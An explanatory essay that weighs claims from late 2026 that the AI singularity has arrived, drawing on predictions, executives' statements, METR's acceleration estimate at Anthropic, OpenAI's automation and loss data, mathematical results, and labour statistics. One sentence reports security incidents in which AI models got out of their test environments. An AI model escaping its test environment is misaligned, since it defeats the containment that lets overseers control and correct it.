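Good's prediction failed most clearly, although he had said only that such a machine was more likely than not. Moravec's first prediction is harder to judge because the result depends on the estimate of the brain's speed. He put it at about 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second, which the fastest supercomputer had passed by 2002. Supercomputers reached Kurzweil's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> in 2011, a year after the predicted date, and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> for a simple brain model in 2022. By Moravec's estimate, supercomputers were fast enough years before anyone knew how to make them intelligent, so hardware trends are a poor guide to when intelligence will arrive.

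The dates also partly support the suspicion of wishful thinking, because each man picked one he had some chance of living to see: Good would be 84 at the end of 2000, Vinge 86 at the end of 2030, Moravec 92 at the end of 2040 and Kurzweil 97 in 2045. Kurzweil intends to live that long, and with the doctor Terry Grossman he has written manuals of diet, exercise and supplements to help readers "live long enough to live forever". But the men were between 39 and 57 when they made these predictions, and anyone of that age who looks 20 to 40 years ahead will usually pick a date they might live to see. Wishful thinking also fits Vinge poorly, since he did not look forward to the singularity. He died in 2024.

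The deadlines for two of the predictions are close. Vinge's is so vague that people will probably still be arguing in 2031 about whether it came true. Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor on the Turing test will be easier to settle, but he could win it without being right that the singularity will come in 2045, since a program that passes for a person in conversation may not be able to design a program better than itself.

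## Has the singularity begun?

In July 2026, Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced within days of each other that the singularity had arrived, more than four years before the latest date Vinge had predicted. Other leaders of AI companies have made similar claims. They mean different things by "singularity," and the evidence for its arrival is far stronger in some senses than in others.

### What the company heads claimed

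A year earlier, Altman (2025) had made a milder claim in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", though things were so far "much less weird" than one might expect. Shivam points to a more careful passage, where Altman describes a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from an AI system that updates its own code without help. So in 2025 he was claiming that AI had begun to help people build better AI, which few people in the field would dispute.

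In July 2026 Sam Altman dropped his earlier caution and told the podcast *Relentless* that "we're now, like, in the singularity". He called it the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and expected it to be "hugely positive". Elon Musk had posted "We are in the Singularity" on X three days before the episode came out. As Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* explains, Musk was pointing to AI systems that had surpassed their presumed limits, for example by solving open mathematical problems.

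Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in May 2026 that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the progress of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal. Taken literally, these descriptions mean that the singularity had not happened yet.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case on 17 October, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In the text, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he declared that "the singularity is here", meaning that AI was advancing science and technology so quickly that people would struggle to keep up. He cited AI's work on mathematics, drug candidates and laboratory robots, and stressed that much of it came from the same underlying models. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produced almost ten times as much code as in the company's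 first four years.

Clark quoted Vinge's sentence about greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, but his own evidence is mostly about people working faster with AI. The code figure is weak evidence even of faster work, because a researcher who writes ten times as much code doesn't necessarily make ten times as many discoveries.

### What the doubters said

When Forbes asked Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, whether the singularity had arrived, he answered, "No, and nor does Altman," TechCentral reports. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. That forecast supports Russell's answer if the singularity means machines designing their successors, but it is irrelevant if the term only means very fast progress. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of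 Louisville, rejected the weaker meaning: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because today's systems don't keep learning as they work. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* he compared them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This is a handicap in research, where it is important to know what failed last month. Companies can partly make up for this by training each model on what earlier ones did, but then the learning happens once per model instead of every day.

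The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word. He takes it to mean a step beyond AGI. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have listed ten things that AI would have to do as well as the best human experts, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Marcus was writing before November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Many mathematicians would call that proof a Nobel-calibre discovery, but it doesn't complete the list.

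Marcus also argued that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and that greed is the main reason they don't. There is some evidence that they can, since OpenAI paused part of its training work in the summer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", even if the companies agree that somebody should. Both men can be right, because a company can halt its own work for a few weeks, but competition makes a long halt very unlikely, as Vinge argued in 1993.

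Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", although he had said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved. The two statements are compatible if AGI doesn't lead to runaway change.

Some commentators said the singularity had begun, citing as proof security incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments. But those models were pursuing goals that people had set for them.

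Nearly everyone who announced the singularity makes money from AI. Altman, Musk and Clark help to run companies that sell it, and Hassabis's laboratory belongs to Google. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, accused Musk and the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Huang also has a stake, since he sells chips to these companies, and he disagreed when the head of Anthropic called for them to slow down. Someone without a stake needs to check the claims on both sides. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, told TechCentral that the companies will hold much of the relevant evidence at first, so outsiders depend on what they choose to disclose.

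### Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast

METR had more access to an AI company than any other outside group. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They studied records on computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

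The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Calculation | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
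| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than its rivals' are.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for roughly 80 per cent of it. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR calls this estimate very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put AI's effect on their own productivity much higher, at about 12 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered those polls very weak evidence because the staff answered with little effort and because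 one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

There are other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate general improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training computers doesn't fully rule out this explanation, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

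Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic used its right to redact METR's report on the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His two reasons, safety and commercial sensitivity, are plausible, though Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Still, the finding of a speed-up is awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, and METR criticised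 Anthropic in a companion review for understating the acceleration in its August risk report.

Even if the estimate of about two is right, it doesn't show that AI progress has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still more than double the pace of progress.

### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI's figures are less dramatic but more detailed. Its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The results varied widely with the type of work.

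| Task | Share that agents finished unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures would overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, and understate it if they began delegating harder work.

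Naam draws a pessimistic conclusion from the same data. At OpenAI, agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for badly specified tasks. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates from standard tests are more than thirty times as long. He is right that tests exaggerate how reliable agents are in real work. But a researcher doesn't need an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, as long as checking its work takes much less time than doing it. OpenAI's researchers seem to value the help highly. In a survey, their median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months to keep their agents.

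People still supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. This evidence comes from a few interviews about two models, but it is the kind that would show AI starting to drive its own improvement.

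This help has so far had a modest effect on the models themselves. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the capabilities index, while Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 per cent higher, but the two figures cover different periods.

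Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that the laboratory's internal index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. He may have been counting any help from AI, however small. Until Google publishes newer figures, the steady index is better evidence than the interview.

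### The curve that bent in 2026

OpenAI also released a measurement that companies usually keep secret, the pretraining loss. In pretraining, engineers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text, before they teach it to answer questions. The loss is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model remains about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

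Small gains in prediction have evidently brought large gains in ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki matches levels of loss on a sample of the company's own code to the abilities that appeared at each. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, that is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens. Productive step-by-step reasoning came with GPT-4, at about 0.91, and breakthroughs in mathematics came at about 0.76, equivalent to about 2.1 tokens.

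Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This is the most striking sign of acceleration in the published data, and also the easiest to misread. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) supports this explanation, writing that OpenAI struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. On this account, the earlier trend was unusually flat, so almost any recovery would look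 dramatic by comparison.

The measurement may also mislead. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz reports this concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but doubts it. General capability indices also show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note that offers a hypothesis to explain the mismatch. Models may differ in how well they use long answers, which a test of predicting one token at a time would miss.

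The next year or so should help distinguish between the explanations. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. Pachocki instead thinks AI could bring an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics.

### Mathematics

The case for a sudden change is strongest in mathematics. In July 2026, mathematicians working with Anthropic's Fable 5 model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old open problem in algebra. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least ten years, and verified them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Pachocki recalled that after one upgrade to the company's model, answers to long-standing questions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

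On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge said he had guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

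*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025. By this measure, mathematics has sped up far more than any company's AI research.

However, the count doesn't show that mathematics will keep accelerating. A new model can solve every famous problem within its reach in a few months, and then the rate may drop until a better model arrives. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because its answers are easy to check. Designing a new AI model is harder for AI to speed up, since the only real test may be an expensive training run.

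### Jobs and growth

The economy shows much less sign of a singularity. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, HRD America reported, although hiring had stalled and employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they created. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. Some of these losses may also be temporary. Marcus points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people.

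Younger workers may be more affected. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

In January the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by a little over 3 per cent in 2026, about the rate of the 2010s. The forecast came before most of the year's AI results, but no economy is growing anywhere near as fast as in the next era Robin Hanson imagined, when output would double within days. So far, AI has most clearly affected growth through the money that companies spend on it. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend, which is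 more than all the layoffs in its count.

These figures are evidence against a transformed economy, but they provide little evidence for or against a loop inside AI laboratories. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so the loop could run for some time before the unemployment rate changed.

### Applying each meaning

If the singularity means that AI progress is speeding up, it has begun. Anthropic's index, OpenAI's loss data and the mathematical results all suggest a speedup, though of different sizes, while Google's index does not. Clark's lecture holds up best under this definition. He also predicted that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years, which remains a forecast outside mathematics and software.

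The criterion that change becomes unpredictable is partly met. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects new abilities in OpenAI's next models and admits that the company doesn't know what they will be, or whether it is testing for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the models are also getting harder to measure. Forecasters have been surprised too, since *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of at most 1.3 times.

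But Vinge's singularity involves more than missed forecasts, because in it minds beyond human understanding direct events. Today's researchers can still explain roughly why their models improved, and outsiders can still argue sensibly about what will happen next year.

AI improvement has not yet become a self-sustaining loop. By McCandlish's account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028, and the company says it doesn't know how to achieve full self-improvement safely. The loop seems to be getting stronger, since METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Progress that kept speeding up while a company's staff and computers stayed the same would be much better evidence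 of a self-sustaining loop than another doubling, but no company has published such evidence.

Change has not become infinitely fast, and nothing in the 2026 data points towards it. The closest sign is the shrinking gap between Anthropic's successive leading models, which Shivam gives as 444 days, then 186, then 73, and about 60 on average in 2026. If each gap after a 60-day one were a fifth shorter than the one before, all the gaps together would add up to 300 days, and infinitely many models would come out before the end of 2027.

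That calculation mistakenly uses the time between releases as the generation time, the time one model takes to help produce the next. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to gw. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October, so its runs must have overlapped, or the later models must have reused parts of earlier ones. Either method lets a company release models more often, but neither shortens a new large run.
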